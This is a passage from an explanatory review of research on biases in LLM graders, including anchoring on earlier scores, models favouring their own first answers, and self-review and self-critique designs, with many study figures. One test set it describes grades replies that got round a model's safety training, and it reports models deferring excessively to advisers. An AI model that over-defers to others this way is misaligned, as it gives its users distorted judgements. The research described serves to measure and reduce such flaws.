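GPT-4.1 gave the summary 4.245 without metadata. Averaging that with an earlier score of 1.0, with a weight of 0.267 on the earlier score, gives 3.38. Doing the same with an earlier score of 3.9 gives 4.15. These results are surprisingly close to the fitted scores of 3.42 and 4.20. On this text, GPT-4.1's scores were almost exactly what combining two noisy opinions would produce, and the experiment doesn't distinguish that from anchoring.

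The same explanation fits the other results poorly. Someone who weighs an earlier score as evidence should lower their own score much more for a 1.0 than for a 3.9. When the prompt warned GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier score, the model still lowered its own by the same amount for both. The warning also covered the earlier failure, so the model should have disregarded it even if that failure, which was the same in every case, was the useful evidence.

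The prior score also supposedly belonged to an earlier draft, so it might be evidence about the writer, but it is much weaker evidence about the revised text. And the formula requires independent errors. If the same model gave both scores to much the same text, they probably share the same errors, and the earlier score adds little information.

Anchoring also seems to depend on how much a model knows. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on estimation questions. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 for general knowledge and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities, where the model more or less repeated the anchor. The anchor was the only information available about an invented quantity, so using it may have been rational, as the paper acknowledges. A grader falls between these two cases because it has the text but may be unsure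 what score the text deserves.

Even if a grader uses an earlier score sensibly, its new score is no longer an independent second opinion. Suppose one grader gives a report 2.0, and another would give it 4.0 on its own but gives it 3.5 after seeing the 2.0. A developer who averages the two scores gets 2.75 instead of 3.0, because the low score has counted twice. With independent scores, the developer could choose how much weight to give each, but here they don't know how much weight the second grader gave the first score.

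The objection is stronger against the compliance results, because every earlier label in those tests was deliberately wrong. In real use the older model was right about half the time, and showing GPT-4.1 a correct label would presumably have prevented some errors. The tests did not measure that benefit, so they do not show whether displaying the label makes the whole system less accurate.

A more direct test would be to tell the grader how reliable the earlier score is. If the grader moves as far towards a score described as random as it does towards one described as reliable, it isn't treating the score as evidence. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not include this condition.

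### Scores attached to reference answers

Many grading prompts also contain a score for a different piece of work, a reference answer included to show what, for example, a 5 looks like. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, began studying this after they added a single example of a 4-point answer to a grader for a financial assistant and the scores of unrelated answers shifted.

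Researchers tested five graders, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on two sets of answers with human scores. The prompt contained either no reference answer or one with a score from 1 to 5. When the reference had a score between 1 and 4, the graders tended to give the answer under review a score close to the reference's. This tendency was especially clear in DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 models.

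This looks like anchoring, but the graders could have been reacting to the reference text, which changed along with the score. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to write a new reference answer for each score from 1 to 4, so a reference with a score of 2 was also a worse text than one with a 4. Attaching different scores to the same reference would separate the effect of the score from the effect of the text.

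Reference answers with full marks worked much better. They changed 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores on one of the sets, while reversing the order of the rubric changed 23.6%. Yet the new scores were among those that agreed best with human ratings, and they did not cluster around 5. Something in the prompt can therefore change many of a grader's scores and make the grader more accurate. Li and colleagues recommend using only references with full marks.

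### Where anchoring arises inside a model

Huang and colleagues used a method called activation patching to find where in a model's internal calculations the anchor affects the answer. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. They first ran the model normally and saved these numbers. They then ran it again with noise added to certain tokens, such as the anchor, which disrupted the answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored the saved numbers for one token at one layer. If restoring them brought back much of the original output, the model was relying on that token at that layer.

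Huang and colleagues did this for ten estimation questions in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers. They concluded that anchoring is shallow, meaning that it happens early in the calculation. The result could also mean that other tokens had already picked up the anchor's influence by the middle of the model, since layers pass information between tokens. Restoring the anchor itself would then make no difference, even though its influence could still reach the answer through those other tokens.

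Owusu and colleagues instead traced the connections between parts of the model, using 100 multiple-choice estimation questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the connections that carried the anchor's influence were mostly in the earlier layers, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding. In Qwen2.5 7B they were in the middle and later layers, so the anchor's influence is not "shallow" in every model.

Owusu and colleagues also found that low and high anchors affect the model through many of the same internal connections. About two-thirds of the most important connections were the same for both, and those found with one kind of anchor explained the effect of the other almost as well. A single internal correction might therefore work for both low and high anchors. But the connections matched less reliably between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, so developers would have to check the correction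 again after further training.

These studies used estimation questions, but Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied graders in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They added misleading notes to answers, including one that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, which is fairly close to showing a low earlier score. They then compared the internal numbers in three open models with and without each note, and called the typical difference a bias direction.

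Adding this difference to the model's calculations lowered the scores of answers without a note. Subtracting it when answers had a note brought their scores back towards normal. Random changes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. The interventions worked in layers 15 to 31, later than the layers that Huang and colleagues identified, but the two studies measured different things. Xu and colleagues looked at the last token before the score, where a note's influence must eventually arrive.

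The researchers calculated each direction only from cases where the note moved the score by at least two points out of ten, so the directions may describe weaker effects less well. They also point out that shifting scores this way does not prove that the model normally produces the bias by the same mechanism. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not provide for their commercial models. Developers who use those models can still control what goes into the prompt.

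## A model's own first answer, shown or hidden

A grader that repeats its earlier verdict in a conversation may have read the work again and reached the same result, or it may have followed the verdict it could see. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* by hiding a model's first answer in half of their trials. They used factual questions, not grading tasks, so the effects may be larger or smaller in graders. The team, from Google DeepMind and University College London, released the paper in July 2025 and published a later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

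### Two answers to one question

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Each question named a city and gave two possible latitudes, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was 50% above or below the true latitude, and Gemma chose correctly about three times in four.

Gemma gave its answer and then received a second message. In the shown condition, the first answer stayed in the conversation. In the hidden condition, the researchers replaced the answer's letter with "xx" and told the model they had done so. A language model has no record of its earlier replies except the text it receives, so this removed the answer completely. The same experiment would be impossible with people, because they remember what they said.

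The second message also described another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and gave its answer as advice. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, contradicted it or was blank. The researchers invented this other model and wrote its advice to fit each trial. Two displays, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy made 36 versions of the second message, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions with each.

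The researchers measured confidence using the probabilities that Gemma assigned to the letters a and b. These were too extreme, so the researchers used 40,000 other questions to adjust them until confidence roughly matched the share of correct answers. A raw probability of 97%, for example, became about 74%. The researchers tracked confidence in the option that Gemma chose first, even when it later switched.

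### The effect of seeing the answer

Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was shown. When the first answer was shown and the advice was blank or agreed with that answer, Gemma never changed it.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed its answer in 85.0% of trials with contrary advice and almost none with agreeing advice. Given the average across all three types of advice, it must have changed its answer in about 12% of trials with blank advice. Blank advice gave Gemma no new information, so those changes are comparable to the random variation from asking the same question again. They were more common when Gemma's confidence in its first answer was low.

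Showing Gemma its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, in a regression that accounted for the advice.

An earlier score from another evaluator may be real evidence, so it is hard to say how far a grader should move towards it. That problem is much smaller here, because Gemma wrote its first answer without any reasoning. The letter was a random draw from probabilities that the model could compute again from the same question, so seeing it should have given Gemma no new evidence that the answer was right. A verdict reached after long reasoning is different, because the reasoning may have found something that a second attempt would miss.

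Kumaran and colleagues call the effect choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to credit the options they chose with more good features. They cite an experiment in which participants first made a two-way choice about the direction of a field of moving dots, then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned heavily towards their first choice. A grader that writes "pass" before giving a number similarly makes a two-way choice before a finer judgment.

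### Too much weight on disagreement

Gemma made the opposite error when the advice contradicted it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the confidence it should have had. If p is its confidence in option b, and an adviser with accuracy q recommends option a, then:

new confidence in b = p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy recommends a. The top of the fraction is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, and the bottom is 0.24 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.38. The new confidence should be 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.63. An ideal reasoner would become less confident but still answer b.

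With its first answer hidden, Gemma changed its confidence after disagreeing advice by 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, on average. In the example, its confidence in b would fall by 0.43 instead of 0.17, from 0.80 to 0.37, so Gemma would switch to a. After agreeing advice, the change was only 1.095 times the ideal. If the same adviser had recommended b, confidence should have risen from 0.80 to 0.90, and Gemma's would have risen to about 0.91.

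The confidence levels at which Gemma switched answers show the same problem. Under Bayes' rule, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its confidence in its own answer. The table gives the confidence at which contrary advice changed half of the hidden answers.

| Adviser's accuracy | Bayes' rule | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

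On a question with two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should not change an answer. Yet it overturned most of Gemma's answers with confidence below 0.77, even though the prompt stated that 50% was random chance.

Contrary advice changed 85.0% of answers when the first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was shown. Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the average confidence boost from seeing the answer and found that, even when the answer was shown, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence about twice as far as it should have.

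They suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential, but did not test this. They also note that simple sycophancy, a tendency to go along with others, should exaggerate the effect of agreement as well as disagreement.

### Results in other models

Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview (an early OpenAI reasoning model) also changed their first answers less often when they could see them. All three are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. The table's first column of figures gives the difference between the hidden and shown conditions, averaged over all advice. The last column gives the effect of contrary advice relative to Bayes' rule when the first answer was hidden.

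| Model | Fewer changes when shown (points) | Changed by contrary advice, hidden | Changed by contrary advice, shown | Effect relative to Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available |

The researchers could not get o1-preview's probabilities, so they measured its changes of answer but not its confidence. They tested it on only 150 questions per condition. A 7B chat model from DeepSeek could not follow the advice, and changed its answer more often when the advice agreed with that answer (47.2%) than when the advice disagreed (33.7%).

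GPT-4o differed from the other models. With blank advice, it changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden and only 0.7% when they were visible. With contrary advice, however, showing GPT-4o its answer barely reduced how often it changed that answer.

Kumaran and colleagues also compared each model's final confidence with the ideal. Positive numbers mean the model was too confident in its first answer, and negative numbers mean it was not confident enough.

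| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| Blank | Shown | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Agrees | Hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
| Agrees | Shown | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Disagrees | Shown | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

When the two Gemma models can see their first answer and the advice disagrees with it, the boost from seeing the answer partly offsets their overreaction to the advice. The larger model ends up almost exactly right on average. It would be unwise to rely on this, because the two errors have different causes and don't come close to cancelling in GPT-4o.

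The effects also appeared on questions with more than two options. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model of these effects to Gemma 3 12B's behaviour on four-option trivia questions, and the fitted model closely predicted Gemma's behaviour on school maths problems.

### Copying or ownership

The bias does not seem to come from Gemma just copying the visible answer without processing the question again. The researchers had Gemma pick the even number from a pair of two-digit numbers, a task it could do perfectly, and in some trials they replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted answers, but only 8.8% of its own correct ones. If it had only been copying, it would have kept both equally often.

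This rules out pure copying, but Gemma still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers on a task where it otherwise made no mistakes. Some of those trials contained advice, which may have contributed. A wrong answer about even numbers is also much easier to recognise than a doubtful score of 3 out of 5 for an essay.

Another explanation is that models give more weight to text in the prompt than to facts learned in training. In the latitude task, the first answer was in the prompt but the correct latitude was not. To test this explanation, the researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt. Gemma changed 17.2% of shown answers and 33.2% of hidden ones, a difference of 16 points, compared with 19 in the main experiment. This reduction was not significant according to the paper's main text, but was significant according to a figure caption. Either way, most of the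 bias remained. This version is closer to grading, because a grader has the work it is judging in its prompt.

The bias disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed 33.2% of shown answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, not a significant difference. The researchers conclude that the bias comes from self-consistency and is not simply anchoring on any earlier answer.

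Answers from other sources can also mislead a grader. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 often followed a wrong label from an older model. Their experiment and Kumaran's used different models and tasks, and Kumaran's prompt described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which gave Gemma little reason to rely on it. A grader may both anchor on outside verdicts and give extra weight to its own.

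Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on whose answer it appears to be. They used six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They placed a proposed answer to a multiple-choice exam question in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, then measured the model's confidence that the answer was correct.

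Confidence in the same answer was higher when it appeared in the model's turn. The average increase was between 0.16 and 0.27, depending on the confidence measure. The effect ranged from 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B on one measure to 0.46 for Qwen3 30B on another. The researchers tested all four options for every question, so many of the answers in the model's turn were ones it would not have chosen. A model can therefore favour an answer it didn't produce if the conversation presents that answer as the model's own.

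Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that confidence matched accuracy better when the answer was in the user's turn, and they recommend putting it there as a remedy. However, three of the four options on each question were wrong, so almost anything that lowered an overconfident model's confidence on every option would have improved the match. The benefit could be smaller for a model checking only its own best answer.

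Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, studied language model agents in evaluation tasks, which are closer to grading. Choice-supportive bias depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the prompt and how much context they preserved. It increased when agents perceived themselves as in control, and may be weaker in larger models. Some agents still did better than people on similar tasks.

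### Judges that reuse another model's answer

A judge can also rely on a previous answer when predicting another model's next answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave judges a yes/no question, a model's answer and a follow-up question, and asked them to predict the model's answer to the follow-up. The judge has to decide how far the earlier answer still applies, though it is predicting an answer rather than grading one.

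In one example, the first question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the model had answered no. The follow-up question was whether they could if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of real pins. A judge that repeats the "no" ignores the modification.

The judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, predicted first without an explanation from the answering model and then with one. The explanation was either a chain of thought or a justification written after the answer. Hong and Roth measured how often each prediction repeated the original answer.

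When GPT-4.1 was shown GPT-4's explanations, it repeated the original answer 2 to 10 percentage points less often on all seven types of follow-up question. The reductions were often larger when the original answer was factually wrong. In those cases, both judges repeated the wrong answer 20 to 30 points less often on follow-ups that language models had written freely, and GPT-4.1 repeated it 1 to 15 points less often on follow-ups made by more controlled edits.

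A judge that repeats the original answer can be correct even if that answer is factually wrong, because the judge has to predict what the model will say, not what is true. The model gave a different answer on only 35% to 53% of the follow-ups, depending on their type. Hong and Roth report how much the judges' reuse of the original answer changed, but not how often they reused it to begin with, so the judges may have started above or below the right rate. They also did not test judges that could not see the original answer, which would be necessary to measure an anchoring effect.

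Explanations improved the judges' accuracy by an average of about 15 points for GPT-4.1 and 30 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but much of the gain came from the judges attempting more predictions. They could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. For example, with GPT-4's chain of thought and follow-ups written by GPT-4, the share of predictions GPT-4.1 attempted rose from 76.8% to 91.9%, but its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%.

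Explanations helped people even less. Among 28 volunteers, they raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 5-point scale, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Showing a grader the reasons for an earlier verdict may still be better than showing the verdict alone, because the grader can check the reasons. But an explanation can be persuasive without being relevant, as Hong and Roth found in some of the volunteers' written comments.

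### Hiding the first answer

For a developer who wants a second opinion on the same work, the simplest remedy is again to leave the first verdict out of the prompt. When Gemma 3 12B received no advice, hiding its first answer removed almost all of its overconfidence. Leaving the verdict out stops the model from treating it as evidence that it is correct, but the second verdict may not be better, because some of the extra changes of verdict are noise.

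A fresh call is probably better than replacing the verdict with "xx". GPT-4o was underconfident by 0.154 even when its answer was hidden and the advice was blank, and it changed more than a third of its answers. It had read in the message that its answer had been replaced and that it could change its answer, which may have made a change more likely.

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes Christian and Mazor's related Self-Blinding method, in which a fresh copy of the model evaluates a decision before it sees context that might bias it. The order matters when that context includes someone else's disagreement, because a grader that sees a reviewer's objection or a user's rebuttal but not its own first verdict may overreact, as Gemma did when it changed 85.0% of the answers that were hidden from it.

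It would be safer to have the grader judge the work without seeing the objection or the earlier verdict, then combine the verdicts outside the model. If a grader and a reviewer disagree on whether the work passes, and the developer knows how often each is right, the formula above gives the probability that the grader is correct. The formula assumes independent errors, as does the weighted average of two scores. This approach is harder to use when the objection contains a new argument, because someone still has to assess the argument.

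Sometimes the verdict has to stay in the prompt, for example when the task is to check whether a written justification supports it. Attributing the verdict to another model removed the bias in Gemma, but could introduce ordinary anchoring in a model such as GPT-4.1.

Developers who use a model's confidence to decide which verdicts to review may miss doubtful ones if they measure it when the model can see its own verdict, because the confidence may then be too high. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) raises a broader doubt about whether the confidence that models report estimates their chance of being right at all.

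## Asking a grader to review its own verdict

Hiding the first verdict is one way to get a second opinion, but many developers instead show the grader its verdict and ask it to look for mistakes. This instruction is a reconsideration prompt if it adds no new argument about the work. Two papers from 2026 tested such prompts on graders. Nearly every grader got worse in one paper, while nearly all improved in the other.

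### Corrected and spoiled verdicts

A review can correct a wrong verdict or spoil a right one. Suppose a grader gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 800 are right. One review corrects 20 of the wrong verdicts and spoils 10 of the right ones, while another corrects 120 and spoils 110. Accuracy rises to 81% in both cases, but the first review leaves 180 of the original mistakes uncorrected, and almost half of the second review's 230 changes make a right verdict wrong.

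Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, separated these two effects in question answering, not grading:

accuracy after = accuracy before × share of right answers kept + (1 − accuracy before) × share of wrong answers corrected

For the bolder reviewer, this gives 0.80 × 0.8625 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.81.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo the same exam questions again, its accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.3%. It corrected 49.6% of its wrong answers but kept only 88.4% of its right answers, and it had started with many more right answers. For every 1,000 questions, it corrected about 78 wrong answers and changed about 98 right ones to wrong.

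The prompt's wording can shift the balance. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on yes/no questions, which it answered correctly 62.3% of the time before the review. The final column is calculated from the formula.

| Reconsideration prompt | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the question again | 86.0% | 29.8% | 64.8% |
| Stresses confidence in right answers | 96.1% | 8.9% | 63.2% |
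| Tells the model to find errors | 54.6% | 62.3% | 57.5% |

Telling the model to find errors doubled the share of wrong answers it corrected, but it then abandoned almost half of its right ones.

More rounds of review don't necessarily help. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats the correction and spoiling rates as constant from round to round. Accuracy then approaches the correction rate divided by the sum of the two rates. For GPT-4 Turbo on the exam questions, that limit is 0.496 ÷ (0.496 + 0.116), or about 81%. Its initial accuracy was higher than that, so review could only lower it.

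Reviewing its own verdicts is a serious risk for a good grader, because most of the verdicts it could change are already right. A grader that is right 95% of the time has 19 right verdicts for every wrong one. If the verdict is simply pass or fail, the review must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one to improve accuracy.

### A second-level judge

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested graders on 534 items from eight datasets, labelled by one human annotator. Six datasets covered unwanted content in chatbot replies: harmful behaviour (113 items), illegal activity (86), brand damage (75), personal information (58), malicious code or phishing (50) and successful attempts to get round a model's safety training (34). In the other two, the grader decided whether a reply was factually correct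 according to a reference (68) or whether two short statements meant the same thing (50).

The grader first wrote a brief explanation and a two-way verdict, such as harmful or not harmful. In a new call, the same model then received the original task and its entire first reply, with instructions to check the reasoning and verdict for errors. It answered "correct" if it agreed, and otherwise wrote a new explanation and verdict. Biskupski and Kleber call this reviewer a second-level judge. The prompt attributed the reply to an unnamed "LLM judge" and did not tell the model that it was reviewing its own work.

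They measured performance with F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the grader flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a grader flags 50 replies, 45 of them correctly, and there are 60 harmful replies in total, its precision is 0.90 and its recall is 0.75. Its F1 is 2 × 0.90 × 0.75 ÷ 1.65, or about 0.82 out of a possible 1.

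When six models reviewed their own replies to each of three initial prompts, F1 fell in nearly all 18 combinations of model and prompt. It fell by an average of 0.01 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it fell most for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. With one of the prompts, Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 rose very slightly. The paper came out in March 2026, but all six models are much older than the strongest models of late 2026.

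A fall of 0.01 is small, about five extra mistakes in 534 verdicts with roughly balanced labels. When Biskupski and Kleber repeated the ordinary grading five times, agreement between runs was as low as 95.5% for some combinations, so asking again can change more than five verdicts. The stronger evidence is that F1 fell in nearly every combination, though the combinations were not independent tests, because they used the same items and only six models.

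Biskupski and Kleber report only F1, not how many wrong verdicts the review corrected or how many correct ones it made wrong. Five extra mistakes could mean that the reviewer made five correct verdicts wrong and corrected none, or that it made 35 wrong and corrected 30. In the first case, the reviewer approves almost everything, perhaps because it can see the first verdict, and a more critical prompt might help. In the second, it finds fault too readily, and a more critical prompt would probably do harm.

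Some of the decline may come from differences in which replies were usable, rather than from changed judgements. Qwen2.5 7B broke the required output format more often when reviewing the more complicated items. The averages weight each dataset by its number of usable replies, so the scores before and after review may not cover exactly the same items.

Biskupski and Kleber take their explanation from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), which found that models often make their answers worse when they review them without outside feedback. According to that paper, the first prompt may already have produced the best answer the model can give, and a follow-up merely distracts it. This explanation fits the small falls in the better models, but confirming it would require the missing counts.

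### A critic that looks for bias

A review may work better if it targets specific kinds of mistakes. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained separate models of various sizes to detect four biases in a grader's verdicts. They gave graders pairs or lists of answers, then altered the answers or the prompt to make a wrong answer more attractive. If a grader was right before the change and wrong after it, they labelled the new verdict biased. A teacher model wrote an analysis of each verdict, and they kept only the analyses that reached the correct label. They trained the detectors on about 1,670 of these analyses.

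The detector reads the grader's verdict and writes an analysis that ends in "yes" or "no". If it finds no bias, the verdict stands. Otherwise the grader reads the analysis and decides again, and the process can repeat. With the 8-billion-parameter detector, the accuracy of eight graders from 2024 rose by an average of 37.2 percentage points on tests of bias towards longer answers. It rose by 9.9 points on tests of bandwagon bias, which is close to anchoring on an outside verdict. In those tests, the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred the wrong answer.

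On the length tests, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 91.2% when it saw the detector's full analysis, but only to 76.4% when it saw just the detector's yes or no.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, asked whether a grader could write the analysis itself. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, which are much newer than the models in the second-level judge experiment, though not the strongest of late 2026. The procedure has three steps:

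1. The grader chooses an answer and gives no explanation.
2. The same model receives the question, the answers, its verdict and a description of one bias. It reasons about whether the bias affected the verdict and concludes yes or no. The prompt tells it to say no in ambiguous cases.
3. The grader sees the question, its earlier verdict and the analysis, and makes a final choice.

The evaluation used the four earlier tests and added three, with 500 items each. In the authority test, the wrong answer cited invented academic sources. In the confidence test, the wrong answer sounded certain and the right answer sounded hesitant. In the formatting test, the wrong answer had headings and typeset equations. The sentiment test, one of the original four, gave wrong answers a cheerful tone and the right answer a gloomy one.

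Each cell below gives the scores for the first verdict, the verdict after an analysis by the trained detector, and the verdict after self-critique, in that order. Scores are percentages of correct choices, except for position bias, where they show how often the grader chose the same answer after the order of the answers changed.

| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
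| Length | 94.0 / 97.8 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 97.2 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 89.4 / 91.6 |
| Position | 87.4 / 82.0 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 76.2 / 78.2 | 83.7 / 60.4 / 87.8 |
| Bandwagon | 95.4 / 96.4 / 97.4 | 88.4 / 91.4 / 92.8 | 90.2 / 92.6 / 96.2 |
| Sentiment | 86.4 / 87.6 / 89.8 | 86.2 / 88.2 / 89.4 | 78.9 / 82.3 / 82.5 |
| Authority | 78.8 / 81.2 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 77.6 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 61.8 / 65.6 |
| Confidence | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.4 / 91.4 / 96.2 | 92.8 / 91.6 / 96.2 |
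| Formatting | 97.6 / 95.0 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.0 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 88.6 / 95.6 |

Self-critique improved 20 of the 21 scores and beat the trained detector on 20. Some of the gains are too small to mean much. Claude's confidence score improved by two verdicts out of 500, and its position score after self-critique varied between 91.2% and 92.6% across nearly identical runs in the same paper.

Yin and colleagues point out that the detector lowered five of the nine scores on the new biases, which it had not seen in training. But unfamiliar biases can't be the whole explanation, because the detector was trained on position bias and still lowered all three position scores, including Gemma's by 23 points.

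Claude is a far stronger critic than the detector, which has 8 billion parameters and builds on an older model, so the results also don't show that graders criticise themselves better than an outsider would. Testing whether it matters who writes the critique would require an outside critic about as strong as Claude.

### Counting the corrections

Yin and colleagues report that Claude's first verdict on the authority test was wrong for 106 of the 500 items. Self-critique corrected 28 of these errors and made none of the 394 correct verdicts wrong.

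A simple warning worked much better than self-critique. Claude read a description of authority bias and then made a single judgement, with no earlier verdict to review. Its accuracy was 90.6%, or 453 items, up from 394 with the ordinary prompt. It was right on 62 of the 106 items it had originally got wrong. Those gains would have raised the total to 456, so Claude must also have got three items wrong that it had previously got right, which the accuracy figure doesn't show.

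Self-critique was cautious partly because the critic had to judge why the grader had chosen an answer rather than whether the answer was right. One question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. Claude chose an answer that said the paper had documented a link with vaccination. In its critique, Claude noted that the paper was fraudulent but concluded that it had probably chosen the answer because it was relevant, not because it sounded authoritative. The wrong verdict stood because the critique found no bias.

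The first step doesn't allow an explanation, so the critic could only infer the reason for the verdict. A critic that checked the answer against the question might have caught the mistake regardless of its cause.

The trained detector's problem is false warnings. On a test set where half the verdicts were biased, the 8-billion-parameter version caught 78.0% of the biased ones, and 84.4% of its warnings were right, which implies that it also flagged about 14% of the unbiased verdicts. In the bandwagon tests, an average of only 12.5% of verdicts were biased. At that rate, more than half of the detector's warnings would be false if its error rates stayed the same. The grader can reject a false warning, but each one could lead it to change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

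### Correcting a bias or reversing it

In every test except the position test, the answer with the suspicious feature was always wrong. A grader could therefore get a perfect score on the authority test by rejecting every answer with a citation. Telling it to watch for authority bias would have given it a strong hint.

The results of Yang, Bao and colleagues suggest that the detector's analysis did more than correct bias. In the length test, Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly in 47.4% of the unaltered pairs, which showed the working for both answers. When the researchers cut the right answer down to its final number, accuracy fell to 20.2%. Removing the bias should have brought it back to roughly 47%, but with the detector's analysis it reached 92.0%. The detector may have solved the maths problem for the grader, or its analysis may have pushed the grader towards the shorter answer. GPT-4o's accuracy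 fell from 92.0% to 71.6% and returned to 91.2% with the analysis, as expected if the analysis only removed the bias.

They also tested the detector on items where the longer answer was always right. A version trained only on yes/no labels got every item wrong because it had learned to treat short answers as correct. The version that wrote out its reasoning still performed well, but Yin and colleagues report no such test for self-critique.

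Yin and colleagues also tried a critic that looked for "any systematic bias" without being told which one. With this general critic, Claude's accuracy rose by 0.8 points on the length test and 2.0 on the authority test, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 when the critic was told the bias. The two critics did about equally well on position and sentiment. They find this encouraging for cases where nobody knows the bias in advance, but most of the benefit on length and authority depended on naming the bias.

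Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, provide some of the missing evidence, though they studied warnings given before a verdict, not reviews afterwards. They told GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash to ignore citations when comparing answers. In some pairs, the answer with citations was right and the plain one was wrong. Accuracy on clear-cut pairs stayed at or above 93.0% whichever answer had the citations, so the warnings did not make these graders reject cited answers wholesale.

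The damage appeared in less obvious cases. In one set of 100 pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the cited answer left out or weakened a step in the supporting evidence. Two human annotators agreed that the plain answer was better in 91 pairs. Some of the stronger warnings made the graders call such pairs ties, so they no longer favoured citations but also missed a real difference in quality. Yin and colleagues' graders had to choose an answer, so their experiment could not have revealed this problem.

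Zhao and colleagues had more success when they removed the distracting feature. One call rewrote both answers in a common format that kept the evidence and reasoning but dropped the citation style, and another call compared them. The grader again chose the better answer between 96.5% and 100% of the time, though the method required an extra call.

### The first verdict stays in view

Both review designs leave the first verdict in the prompt, and a model can be less likely to change an answer it can see, as Kumaran and colleagues found with Gemma 3. Yin and colleagues tested whether the verdict's source matters by telling Claude, acting as the critic, that the verdict was either its own or an external model's. The results differed by at most 0.8 percentage points on any bias, so the stated source seems to matter little when Claude writes the critique. But Claude saw the verdict in both cases,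 so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of seeing it.

The warning may have succeeded on the authority test because the warned grader had no earlier verdict to defend, or because it had more direct advice, including that fake citations do not make an answer more correct. But on the length test, self-critique did better than the warning in all three models. In Gemma, accuracy was 91.6% with self-critique and 75.4% with the warning.

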